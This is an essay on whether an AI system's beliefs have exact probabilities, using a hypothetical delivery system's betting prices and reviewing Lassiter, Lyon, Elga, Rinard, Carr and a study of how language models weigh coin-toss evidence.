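If someone asks the delivery system how likely the shipment is to be late, it may answer "somewhere between 40% and 70%". This could describe an imprecise credence, or the system could have a sharp credence and be reporting something else, such as how often carriers on this route are late. It might also have seen so few deliveries that it expects its credence to change soon. Or its belief may have no exact degree, in which case 40% and 70% are probably not exact either.

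### Uncertainty about a chance

Suppose two carriers serve the route. One is late 40% of the time and the other 70%, and the system thinks it equally likely that either one has the shipment. The system then has second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a probability. Its credence in lateness is nevertheless exact:

p(L) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55

With linear utility, its buying price and selling price are therefore both 55, whereas a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 would leave a gap between them.

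The number of possibilities makes no difference. If the system gives weight wᵢ to the probability function pᵢ, its credence is the weighted average

p*(L) = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(L)

Under each pᵢ, the probabilities of "late" and "on time" add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1, so the weighted averages do too, and p* is an ordinary probability function. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) describes the general case, in which an integral replaces the sum. Adding another level gives the same result, because a system that is unsure whether the two weights should be equal can average over the candidate weights first.

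Lassiter (2020) argues in *Representing Credal Imprecision* that layered models of this kind explain much of what led philosophers to credal sets. In his example, one football match is between two teams you have often watched and know to be evenly matched, and another is between two teams you know nothing about. Most people would give each team a 50% chance in both matches, but would be much less sure of that figure for the unknown teams.

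In Lassiter's hierarchical model, each team has an unknown skill, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team's performance in a match varies around its skill with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the better performance wins. Before any results come in, the model gives team A a 0.5 probability of winning. Because skill varies much more between teams than performance varies between matches, it is about 90% probable that one of the teams has at least a 90% chance of winning, but nothing indicates which. After each team has won 15 of 30 matches, the probability is still 0.5, but the model now implies that the teams are close to equal. Lassiter equates imprecision with the wide distribution over A's chance of winning before the matches, and precision with the narrow distribution after them. In his view, 0.5 has no special status because it is only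 the average of the distribution.

Lassiter explains hesitation in a similar way. If you had to say which of two unnamed German cities is larger, you would probably say that you didn't know. Your estimates of the two populations would be identical, so you would have no basis for an answer. "I don't know" may be the right answer for the same reason when you are asked which of two unknown teams is more likely to win. Lassiter also points out that people speak grammatically without being able to say how many relative clauses they have just used. A person's failure to report an exact credence is therefore weak evidence that they don't have one, and the same is true of a language model that gives a range when asked for a number.

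A system may also be uncertain about its own credence. Suppose its credence in lateness is 0.48, but because it introspects poorly, it thinks there is a 60% chance that its credence is 0.48 and a 40% chance that it is 0.63. If its purchases depend on the credence itself, it buys at prices below 48. If they depend on its estimate of the credence, which averages 0.54, it buys at prices below 54. Either way, a single price separates its purchases from its refusals.

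Defenders of imprecise credence can accept all this arithmetic but reply that it omits what they mean by imprecision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, genuinely suspending judgment seems to involve being willing to refuse both sides of a bet. With a credence of 0.55, the delivery system must find at least one side acceptable, however widely it spreads its probability over the carriers. A credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 lets it refuse both. The numbers 0.4 and 0.7 also mean different things in the two models. In the hierarchical model, the paperwork may show which is right for this carrier, but no paperwork could show which member of a credal set is the true one.

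The two sides partly disagree about what needs explaining. Lassiter uses "credal imprecision" only for a phenomenon, the difference between a definite opinion and an uncertain one, and treats sets of probability functions as one theory of it. His model accounts well for hesitant answers and poor evidence. It does less well with a preference for bets on known chances over bets on unknown ones. He admits that his model has no straightforward explanation for this preference if the agent follows standard decision theory, though he thinks rival theories have trouble with decisions too. Ranges and expressions of doubt are therefore poor evidence of an imprecise credence, because a system with a sharp credence can produce them just as easily. Refusing both sides of a bet is better evidence, if the interpreter can rule out ordinary caution.

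Second-order uncertainty can be imprecise too. Hibshman and Weninger develop a theory in which an agent has a whole set of distributions over its first-order credences. Suppose the delivery system's weight on the less punctual carrier runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Its credence in lateness then runs from 0.46 to 0.58. This range comes from the imprecise weight, not from the uncertainty about which carrier has the shipment. Hibshman and Weninger also conjecture, with some support from simulations, that when such sets contain every possible function, almost all the functions at the highest levels converge on the same uniform distribution over first-order credences. If they are right, adding more levels of ignorance returns the agent to something close to a sharp credence.

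### Credences without exact bounds

A credal set that runs from 0.4 to 0.7 includes 0.4 and excludes 0.399. It is hard to see what fact about the delivery system could put the boundary exactly there. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) says that if credences are imprecise, they are more like clouds than marbles. A cloud has no exact edge, so even perfect instruments could not determine its exact mass. In his view, most credences have no exact bounds either.

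Lyon thinks this is often rational, because evidence is often vague. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportions. An interval from 0 to 0.7 seems a reasonable credence that a random ball is blue. If we know only that *about* 30 balls are black, no exact upper bound seems right. Much of what a delivery system reads is similarly vague, such as a dispatcher's note that a driver is "often late in bad weather". Lyon's argument relies on the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's principle that credences should match the character of the evidence, which Lyon doesn't defend.

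Vague evidence differs from unspecific evidence. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the coin's bias is about 2/3" is vague but specific, while "the bias is definitely between 2/3 and 1" is unspecific but has exact bounds. A credal set can represent the second statement well but can only approximate the first.

Lyon concludes that credal sets and single probability functions are both imperfect models of vague states. He quotes David Christensen's point that Lake Champlain has no exact northern or southern end, but two latitudes still describe its extent far better than one. Patrick Maher objected that some credences, such as one's credence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, have much less definite boundaries than the lake. Maher preferred a single number because it is simpler.

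Lyon adds a third model, the fuzzy credal set, in which each probability function has a degree of membership. For his own credence that it will rain, he draws a curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls gradually on both sides. The peak of 0.8 summarizes the credence's location, and an interval from 0.55 to 0.95 summarizes its spread. The curve has the same mathematical form as a second-order distribution, so someone could read it as one and average it to get a sharp credence of about 0.78. Lyon warns against this because a function's degree of membership is not the probability that it is the correct one. He also does not take the curve literally, since nobody has anything so exact in their head.

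Lyon tested whether location and spread carry different information by asking 350 people for a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess on each of 30 questions about future events. He combined their best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower intervals. On a standard measure of accuracy, the combined forecasts were 7.6% better on average than a simple mean of the best guesses. When he used the midpoints of the intervals instead, the improvement was only 4.8%. Both the intervals and the best guesses therefore contained useful information. But this doesn't show that anyone's credence was vague, because people with sharp credences might also give wider intervals when they know less.

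If Lyon is right, whether a credence is sharp or imprecise is partly a question about which model to use. One researcher might report 0.55 for the delivery system and another a range from 0.4 to 0.7. These reports don't necessarily contradict each other, because the first may summarize where the credence is located and the second how far it spreads. Each researcher would be wrong only if they claimed that their summary was exact.

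This still leaves the question about the system itself. If its credence is a cloud, no single number represents it correctly, so it is imprecise in the sense used here, but it is also false that its credal set is exactly [0.4, 0.7]. Vagueness also differs from the no-fact reading. A vague credence can be definitely near 0.55 and definitely not near 0.2, even if nothing settles whether it extends to 0.4. On the no-fact reading, a quite different credence might describe the system equally well when combined with a different attitude to risk.

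Vagueness is also hard to detect from choices. A system with a sharp credence of 0.55 and noisy choices buys the contract nearly always at 30, less often as the price rises and hardly ever at 80, with no sudden change. One might expect the same pattern from a system with a vague credence. In the logit model with β at 10, the system with the sharp credence buys 82% of the time at 40, half the time at 55 and 18% of the time at 70.

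### The same number on different evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but that either way it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He called this the weight of the evidence. Weight is easiest to measure with a coin of unknown bias. If an observer starts by treating every bias as equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

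p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses (2/4) and after twenty heads in forty (21/42). Another head would raise the first probability to 0.6 (3/5), but the second only to about 0.51 (22/43).

| Evidence so far | Probability of heads now | After one more head | After one more tail |
|---|---|---|---|
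| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With late deliveries in place of heads, the table describes two delivery systems that would both pay up to 50 for the contract today. If the next delivery is late, one will pay up to 60 for the same contract on the delivery after that, and the other only about 51. Both have sharp credences throughout, but they would respond differently to new evidence. Orthodox theorists usually explain weight by this kind of difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a credence resilient or stable if further evidence would change it little.

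Some philosophers argue that thin evidence *ought* to produce an imprecise credence. James Joyce, for example, would represent belief about a fair coin with the single value 0.5 and belief about a coin of unknown bias with the range from 0 to 1. Even if Joyce is right about rational belief, an actual system might have a sharp credence despite having little evidence.

The width of a credal set doesn't reliably measure the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails. Their testimony adds to the evidence but may leave a wide range of credences open. A range can even widen as evidence accumulates. In one of Lyon's examples, a friend says the urn contains between 30 and 60 blue balls, which narrows the credence in drawing blue to a range from 0.3 to 0.6. A more trustworthy friend then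 says the first was lying, and the range returns to roughly 0 to 0.7.

### What 64 coin tosses are worth to a language model

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the weight of beliefs in nine language models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. All nine are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. The task concerned a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads, and the researchers set the model's belief about it in six ways:

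- They showed it a record of tosses, written out one by one.
- They gave it a summary of the record, with the number of heads and tails.
- They told it that a source had reported a certain probability, and how accurate the source had been before.
- They instructed it to assume a certain probability.
- They steered it by adding a pattern to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).
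- They copied activations from the end of a long record into a model that was reading a short one.

Because the last two methods require access to a model's internals, the researchers could use them only on some of the six models that they ran themselves. They read a belief either from the probability that the model gave to heads as the next token or from its answer to a question. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and another for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

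To measure weight, they added the same new tosses to each prompt, usually 16 with either 25% or 75% heads, and fitted the equation

new estimate = c + a × (old proportion of heads) + S × (new proportion of heads)

The weight w = m × a/S, where m is the number of new tosses, is how many new tosses the old belief is worth. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 64. A summary of the 64 tosses should be worth as much as the full record. The models' weights were often very different.

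| Model | Record (heads in next 100) | Summary (heads in next 100) | Record (next toss) | Summary (next toss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
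| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A record of 64 tosses had the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and a summary had the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest, although in the largest models records and summaries had similar weights when the question was about the next toss.

In a simpler comparison that needs no equation, Li and colleagues took records and summaries that had led a model to estimates for the next toss within 0.02 of each other, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models that they ran themselves, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The two estimates moved about equally far only in Qwen3-32B, and only when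 it was asked about the next toss.

Other ways of setting a belief also produced weights that depended on the question. Llama-3.1-8B treated a reported probability as worth 54 observations when asked about the next toss, but never revised it when asked about the next hundred tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, steering produced the same prediction as a real record. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect of steering, but a neutral passage of the same length about a library did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief lasted about as well as a natural one.

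Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of their evidence and instead estimate its amount from the text each time they answer. Results from three of the models support this explanation. When these models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion, and they then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted, its answer nearly always matched the miscount. The researchers could test three proprietary models only through their ordinary replies, a different method from the one used for the table, so the weights are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, but the researchers could not switch off Claude's reasoning, and it reasoned before almost every answer. GPT-6 Sol gave the record about the right weight and the summary a weight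 of 39 to 49.

None of this shows that the models' credences are imprecise. A model that gives 64 tosses the weight of 20 revises its credence too readily, but it may have one exact credence before the new tosses and another after them, as would an ideal observer who had seen only 20 tosses. Differences between records and summaries are more puzzling, because the two contain the same relevant information. But they are different contexts, so an instance that has read a record may have a different sharp credence, or different dispositions to revise it, from an instance that has read a summary. The model would then be inconsistent across equivalent descriptions, but this wouldn't make either instance's credence imprecise.

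Some of the instability comes from averaging. When Qwen3-235B had read a summary and then the new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next hundred tosses repeated the old proportion, while the rest used the new evidence in various ways. Its weight of 100 describes this mixture of answers and may not describe any individual answer.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting an imprecise credence. Its questions asked for a number, and Li and colleagues averaged over the numbers that a model might give. A model with a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 would still have had to answer with a single number, and the average would have looked like a sharp credence. Li and colleagues did not offer the models bets on the coin, which could have revealed a gap between the prices at which a model would buy and sell the same bet.

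Two ways of measuring the same belief can disagree, and this is the result that looks most like imprecision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of heads as the next token rose by 0.74 for each unit increase in the proportion of heads in a 64-toss record, while the model's estimate for the next hundred tosses rose by only 0.02. No single credence fits both results. But if the model had a credal set containing both answers, either would be permissible for either purpose, and in fact each way of asking consistently produced its own kind of answer. This looks more like two sharp credences that the model has failed to reconcile than one imprecise credence.

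## Whether a tie between interpretations makes belief imprecise

For an interpretationist, it can seem a short step from several equally good interpretations to an imprecise credence. A system's beliefs are whatever makes best sense of its dispositions. If several probability functions make equally good sense of them, nothing further could make one of those functions the correct one. Hájek and Smithson use this idea to argue that even a rational agent can have indeterminate credences:

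1. An agent's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that rationalise its behavioural dispositions as well as possible.
2. This set may contain more than one probability function.
3. If it does, the agent's credal state is indeterminate.

A probability function and a utility function together rationalise a choice if the choice has the highest expected utility according to them.

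*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar possibility. Testing a tool that detects when an AI system is deceiving someone requires some idea of what the system believes, which researchers can get by looking for the beliefs and goals that predict its behaviour. People usually know what a dog wants when there is unattended food about, so they can infer some of its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, researchers are often unsure about the goals as well as the beliefs. A footnote adds that many similar attributions might yield identical predictions "in the situations we care about", and that there may be no ground truth about which is correct.

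For an interpretationist, though, the situations that researchers care about are only a small part of the evidence.

### Ties that survive every disposition

Hájek and Smithson's first premise concerns all of the delivery system's dispositions, so the two choices on record can't establish a tie between interpretations. If the system would buy the lateness contract at any price below 55 and decline it at any price above, only a credence of 0.55 fits these dispositions, assuming that its utility is linear in money and that it maximises expected utility.

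Some ties between interpretations might remain even when all the system's dispositions are known. Suppose the system cannot process fractions of a unit, or contracts worth more than 100. Offered a contract that pays 100 if a claim is true, it buys at 54 and declines at 55, and it has no disposition concerning a price of 54.5. Every credence in the claim from 0.54 to 0.55 then fits its dispositions equally well. Wider ties can arise when the system's utilities are also unsettled, as in Levi's dispute with Jeffrey.

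A tie can also arise when no sharp credence fits the system's behaviour perfectly. Suppose the system would buy the lateness contract at any price up to 40, sell it at any price from 70 upwards, and do neither in between. If utility is linear, no sharp credence makes all of this rational. With a credence of 0.5, the system should buy at prices from 40 to 50 and sell at prices from 50 to 70, so it errs over a range of 30 units. With a credence of 0.65, it errs over 25 units by failing to buy and 5 by failing to sell. By this count, all the credences from 0.4 to 0.7 tie at 30 units of error, and every credence outside that range has more.

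But "as well as possible" could also take into account how bad each error is, measured by the expected gain that the system gives up. At a credence of 0.4 or 0.7, the system gives up an average of 15 per error. At 0.55 it gives up only 7.5, the lowest average for any credence, so 0.55 fits best and there is no tie. Whether the second premise is true of this system therefore depends on how the interpreter measures fit.

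### An exact credence, but no fact about which

The step from a tie to indeterminacy is harder to assess, because "indeterminate" can mean two things here. Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, helps to separate them. The word "tall" has no exact cut-off, but many exact cut-offs would fit the way people use it. On this theory, the statement that someone is tall is determinately true if it is true on all of these cut-offs, and indeterminate if it is true on only some.

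Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013) treats the probability functions in a credal set like these cut-offs. Rinard is determinately less confident that she will someday find a four-leafed clover than that a fair coin will land heads, because every function in her set assigns the clover a lower probability. But it is indeterminate whether her credence in finding one is 0.09992 or 0.10001, because different functions assign it different probabilities.

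Now suppose that all the functions from 0.4 to 0.7 tie as interpretations of the delivery system. The supervaluationist's verdicts differ from those that follow if the functions make up a credal set in Levi's sense:

| Statement about the system | If the functions are tied interpretations | If the functions together are its belief state |
|---|---|---|
| It is more confident of lateness than of a 30% chance event | Determinately true | True |
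| Its credence in lateness is 0.55 | Indeterminate | False |
| Its credence in lateness is some exact number | Determinately true | False |

The last row matters most. Each of the tied functions gives lateness a single probability, so the system has an exact credence on every one of them, but its value differs between functions. Similarly, each acceptable cut-off for "tall" makes some height the lowest that counts as tall, but no height is determinately the lowest. A tie among exact credences therefore supports the claim that no number is determinately the system's credence, but not the stronger claim that the system determinately has no exact credence.

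The two claims have different consequences for choice. Declining the lateness contract at 50 and buying it at 55 is irrational under every one of the tied functions, so the pair of choices is determinately irrational. Levi's theory permits the pair if the system makes the two decisions separately.

Hájek and Smithson may want only the weaker claim. Rinard lists Hájek among the supporters of the supervaluationist interpretation of credal sets, which she calls a standard one. But a reader who takes "indeterminate" in Levi's sense would be wrong to conclude from the argument that the system's belief has no exact degree.

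An interpretationist who wants the stronger claim could point to the wording of the first premise, which identifies the mental state with the whole set of functions. A state that is a set of many functions isn't a state with one exact credence. The stronger conclusion then follows, but only because the interpretationist has assumed most of it in the premise. A coastline can have several equally accurate maps without being a set of maps. The interpretationist needs a further reason to treat the tied functions as parts of one belief, since each might instead be an equally good description of the whole belief.

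A better reply lets the interpreter attribute credal sets from the start, treating a sharp credence as a set with one member. If all the best interpretations attribute a sharp credence, the system determinately has one, even if it is indeterminate which. If none of them does, the system's credence is determinately imprecise. If only some do, it is indeterminate whether the system has a sharp credence, which is one form of the no-fact reading.

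On this approach, the system that buys at up to 40 and sells at 70 or more might well have a determinately imprecise credence. A credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 fits its behaviour perfectly if it trades only when no member of the set implies an expected loss, whereas any sharp credence, combined with ordinary maximisation, implies that the system makes errors. Its credence counts as imprecise because an imprecise interpretation is better than all the sharp ones, not because the sharp ones are tied.

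A researcher who is unsure which case applies can use an interval more cautiously. Rinard proposes reading [0.4, 0.7] as the claim that every number *outside* the interval is determinately not the credence. This implies nothing about the numbers inside, one of which might be the exact credence. On this reading, [0.3, 0.8] also describes the same system accurately, but less specifically. Rinard suspects that no formal description of a belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible, because any exact endpoints would be more precise than the belief.

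### Simplicity, naturalness and charity

Simplicity, as well as fit with behaviour, could help make an interpretation the best. One number is simpler than a set, which seems to favour sharp credences, but Carr points out in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* that the comparison should also include the decision rule. A credal set complicates the description of the agent's belief, but it may allow a simpler rule for how the agent acts.

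The system that buys up to 40 and sells from 70 can be interpreted in at least two ways. On one interpretation, it has the credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 and follows the cautious rule. On another, it has a credence of 0.55 and trades only for an expected gain of at least 15. Each interpretation uses two numbers, so they are about equally simple for this one contract, but they may not be when there are other contracts to explain. If the system demands the same margin of 15 on the toss of a coin it knows is fair, a general demand for a margin explains both cases, while the credal-set interpretation has to attribute to it a strange doubt about the coin. If it demands no margin on the coin, the credal set gives the neater explanation.

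Simplicity helps less in choosing between two sharp credences. The number 0.55 is rounder in decimal notation than 0.5437, but that gives an interpreter no reason to think it is the system's credence.

The philosopher David Lewis, whose work is a source of interpretationism, thought that interpreters should favour naturalness. Other things being equal, they should attribute beliefs and desires about natural properties, such as being green, rather than gerrymandered ones, such as being green until a certain date and blue afterwards. This would exclude an interpretation on which the delivery system just happens to like buying at 40 and dislike buying at 70, and one on which its belief concerns lateness on weekdays and punctuality at weekends. By ruling out strange utilities, naturalness can narrow the range of credences that fit. But 0.48 and 0.63 may both be credences that the shipment will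 be late, and then the naturalness of that content can't favour either.

Charity, the principle of attributing the most reasonable state, looks more promising. Suppose credences of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 that a shipment will be late fit equally well, and the system's context contains records of 100 similar shipments, 65 of which were late. A charitable interpreter attributes 0.65 because it is the most reasonable credence given those records. Much of our evidence about belief is evidence about what the believer has seen.

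Charity is hard to apply when the evidence doesn't support a particular number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no relevant statistics, and no symmetry suggests an answer. Elga says a very natural reply is that your credence should cover a range, such as 10% to 80%.

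Levi, Joyce and Walley hold that evidence of this kind calls for an imprecise credence, however capable the reasoner is. In a passage that Carr quotes, Hájek and Smithson make a similar claim about someone who regards the chance of an event as indeterminate. They compare having a credence sharper than that chance to seeing 4:03 on a digital clock and believing that the time is 4:03 and 36 seconds. If the delivery system's only evidence is a dispatcher's vague remark, an interpreter who accepts these views should, out of charity, attribute a credal set to it.

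Even among interpreters who agree on this, it may be unclear which set to attribute. Some defenders of imprecise credence recommend the whole range from 0 to 1 when there is no evidence at all. Rinard objects that this can make learning impossible. In a delivery version of her example, a carrier is late either every time or one time in ten, and nothing indicates which. If a probability function gives x to the hypothesis that the carrier is always late, a late delivery changes this to

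x / (0.1 + 0.9x)

A function that starts at 0 stays at 0, one that starts at 1 stays at 1, and those in between rise but still fill the whole space. So the range is still 0 to 1 after one late delivery and, in Rinard's version, which uses marbles, after four billion favourable observations. Leaving out the endpoints doesn't change this. If the set had started at 0.01 to 0.99, every function in it would be above 0.99 after four late deliveries. So if the delivery system does become confident that the carrier is always late, its dispositions to learn count against attributing the full range to it at the start, however little evidence it had then.

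Elga argues that perfect rationality requires a sharp credence, whatever the evidence. An interpreter who agrees has a reason to prefer sharp interpretations, but not necessarily any particular one, because Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several sharp probability functions. Carr (2019) argues, relatedly, that evidence whose support is indeterminate places indeterminate requirements on credences, which is compatible with rational credences always being precise. If 0.5 and 0.6 both fit the delivery system's behaviour and are both reasonable, charity leaves them tied. The system would then determinately have a sharp credence, but there would be no fact about which of the two it is.

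An interpreter who relies on charity therefore has to take a position on what rational belief requires. Elga's much-discussed argument on that question uses only two bets.

### Elga's two bets

Let H be a proposition such as "it will rain tomorrow". Elga offers an agent two bets, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at credence p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose 10 | Win 15 | 15 − 25p |
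| Bet B | Win 15 | Lose 10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both bets | Win 5 | Win 5 | 5 |

The agent cares only about money, with linear utility. It knows in advance that both bets are coming, and its opinion about H stays the same throughout. It doesn't have to accept both bets. An agent who is nearly certain of H expects to do better by accepting only Bet B. But refusing both is worse than accepting both whether or not H is true, and the agent can see this beforehand. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would therefore accept at least one of the bets.

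An agent that has a sharp credence and maximises expected utility will accept at least one of the bets, because it accepts Bet A if its credence is below 0.6 and Bet B if its credence is above 0.4, and every credence meets at least one of those conditions. If an agent's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8, its expected gain ranges from −5 to 12.5 for Bet A and from −7.5 to 10 for Bet B. If the agent may choose any E-admissible option each time, it may refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B. The delivery system has the same problem if it refuses both the lateness contract and its mirror image at 45.

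Elga considers several rules that a defender of imprecise credence might adopt:

| Rule | What happens in the two-bet case | Elga's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive: any option that some member favours is acceptable | The agent may refuse both | Refusing both is irrational |
| Midpoint: bet as if the credence were the middle of the range | The agent bets at 0.45 and accepts both | The evidence now determines exact betting odds, which is what imprecise credences were meant to avoid |
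| Narrowing: an action removes the members that oppose it | Refusing Bet A leaves a range from 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent accepts Bet B | The agent changes its mind about the weather without any evidence |
| Planning: an action comes with a plan to act consistently with it later | After refusing Bet A, the agent has to accept Bet B | The plan changes nothing that the agent cares about |
| Sequence: each refusal is rational, but the pair of refusals is not | The agent may refuse either bet, but not both | The same as for planning |

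Elga objects to narrowing by imagining someone whose credence in rain is so imprecise that they could rationally wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. Under the narrowing rule, putting on the poncho would make them confident that it will rain. He objects to planning and sequences by comparing two situations in which Sally considers Bet B, one where she has just refused Bet A and one where she was never offered it. Sally cares only about winnings, and the possible winnings from Bet B are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that the same rational requirements must apply to her in both.

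Defenders of permissive rules can simply deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga admits that he has no further argument on this point and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly. He quotes Seidenfeld's response to a definition of a coward, attributed to General George Marshall, as someone who will take neither side of a bet at certain odds. Seidenfeld was sure that cowards could be rational. Elga also places Levi among those who accept the double refusal, but the passage that he quotes concerns two decisions in separate hypothetical contexts. An agent that follows Levi's advice to consider expected offers together won't plan to refuse both. The harder case is an agent that has already refused Bet A and must now choose whether to take Bet B. (Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledged errors in the original paper, beginning with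 its discussion of a rule due to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin.)

Theorists of resolute choice argue that a rational agent should sometimes follow its plan even when the plan no longer serves its current desires, because agents who keep to their plans do better overall. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, although he grants that he can't do justice to this literature.

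Sarah Moss looks for the answer in the agent's state of mind, so she needs no special decision rule. According to Lennertz's summary in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, she proposes that an agent with an imprecise credence has to *identify* with a precise one when it makes a decision. Lennertz takes identifying to be a kind of acceptance. To accept a proposition in this sense is to rely on it in reasoning for some purpose, perhaps without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence. An agent with the range from 0.1 to 0.8 might accept that the probability of rain is 0.7, and so refuse Bet A and take Bet B. Whether this answers Elga depends on what keeps the agent from accepting 0.7 for the first bet and 0.2 for the second. If the agent sticks to 0.7 throughout, an observer who sees only its bets will find it hard to distinguish from an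 agent whose credence is 0.7.

The supervaluationist reply bears most directly on tied interpretations. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Rinard proposes that an action is determinately permissible if all the functions in the set permit it, determinately impermissible if none does, and otherwise neither. For the range from 0.1 to 0.8, functions that assign less than 0.6 require the agent to accept Bet A, while functions that assign more than 0.6 require the agent to refuse it. So it is indeterminate whether refusing Bet A is permissible, and likewise for Bet B. But no function permits refusing both, so refusing both is determinately impermissible. Elga's critics need this combination, in which each bet is open to some degree but refusing both is ruled out.

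Rinard's approach gives the agent little guidance about Bet A, which is a real weakness in a decision theory. But it avoids Elga's objection by treating the functions as rival ways of making one credence exact, and on each of them the agent has a sharp credence. So even if the two bets give an interpreter a reason not to attribute a determinately imprecise credence, the interpreter can still attribute an exact credence whose value is indeterminate. An interpreter who applied charity using Elga's main premise would favour attributing the indeterminate credence.

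Elga's claim is about perfectly rational agents, and he notes that some rules for imprecise probabilities may describe agents who fall short of that. Charity requires only that an interpretation make a language model as reasonable as its dispositions allow. If the delivery system really would refuse both contracts at 45, even when it knew that both were on offer, no sharp credence would make that rational. An interpreter could say that the system has a sharp credence and doesn't act on it properly, or that it has an imprecise credence and an unwise rule. If Elga is right, both interpretations attribute a fault to the system, and a charitable interpreter has to weigh the faults against each other.

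The midpoint rule raises a different problem for interpretationists. If a system bets only on lateness and applies the rule to a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7, it behaves just like a system with a credence of 0.55. If beliefs are whatever best explains dispositions, it is hard to see what would make the set the correct interpretation. With three or more outcomes, though, the rule can have detectable effects, because midpoints don't always add up to 1, as Carr notes, following Moss. In Walley's football example, the ranges for a win, a draw and a loss have midpoints of 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24. A system that prices bets at these midpoints would sell three contracts, each paying 100 if its result occurs, for about 96 in total, and would be certain to pay out 100.

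### Inner states and measurement scales

Representationalists need not accept that any of this settles what the system believes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede describe a prominent strategy of searching inside language models for representations that could constitute such attitudes, though they want to ground interpretability research in behaviour.

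On a representationalist view, Hájek and Smithson's first premise is false, because a system's mental state depends partly on what is inside it. If something in the delivery system stands for the probability of lateness, has the value 0.55 and guides its choices in the right way, then its credence is 0.55, however many other functions fit its behaviour. The tie would then show only that behavioural evidence is limited, as on the black-box reading. But representationalism doesn't guarantee a sharp credence. The relevant internal state might stand for a range, or there might be no such state. Two systems might also behave alike but differ internally in this respect.

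Carr takes a third view, that a credence is sharp or imprecise only relative to a way of describing the system. Her theory treats attributions of belief as measurements. A pizza can be 14 inches across without any mysterious relation to the number 14. People use numbers to represent sizes because the relations among numbers match the relations among sizes, and they could have used centimetres instead of inches. Likewise, on her theory, an attitude is a cluster of dispositions, and a proposition is a label that helps people keep track of those dispositions.

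A measurement system involves choices that the facts don't dictate. One person might report a bird's velocity and another its speed and direction separately, without either leaving anything out. Carr thinks the difference between precise and imprecise credences is of this kind. If a coin might have any bias, an imprecise model represents the believer's uncertainty about the bias as a single spread-out attitude to the proposition that the coin will land heads. A precise model represents it with further credences about the bias, alongside a credence of 0.5 in heads.

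Carr argues that the two models predict different behaviour only if an agent with a sharp credence maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, which would give it a single price for buying and selling. A sharp agent could instead buy as if the lowest probability it takes seriously were correct and sell as if the highest were. Suppose the delivery system thinks the chance of lateness is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and has a credence of 0.55. Under this rule, it will buy at up to 40 and sell at 70 or more. A credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 produces the same dispositions with the cautious rule, and according to Carr, there need be no psychological difference between the two.

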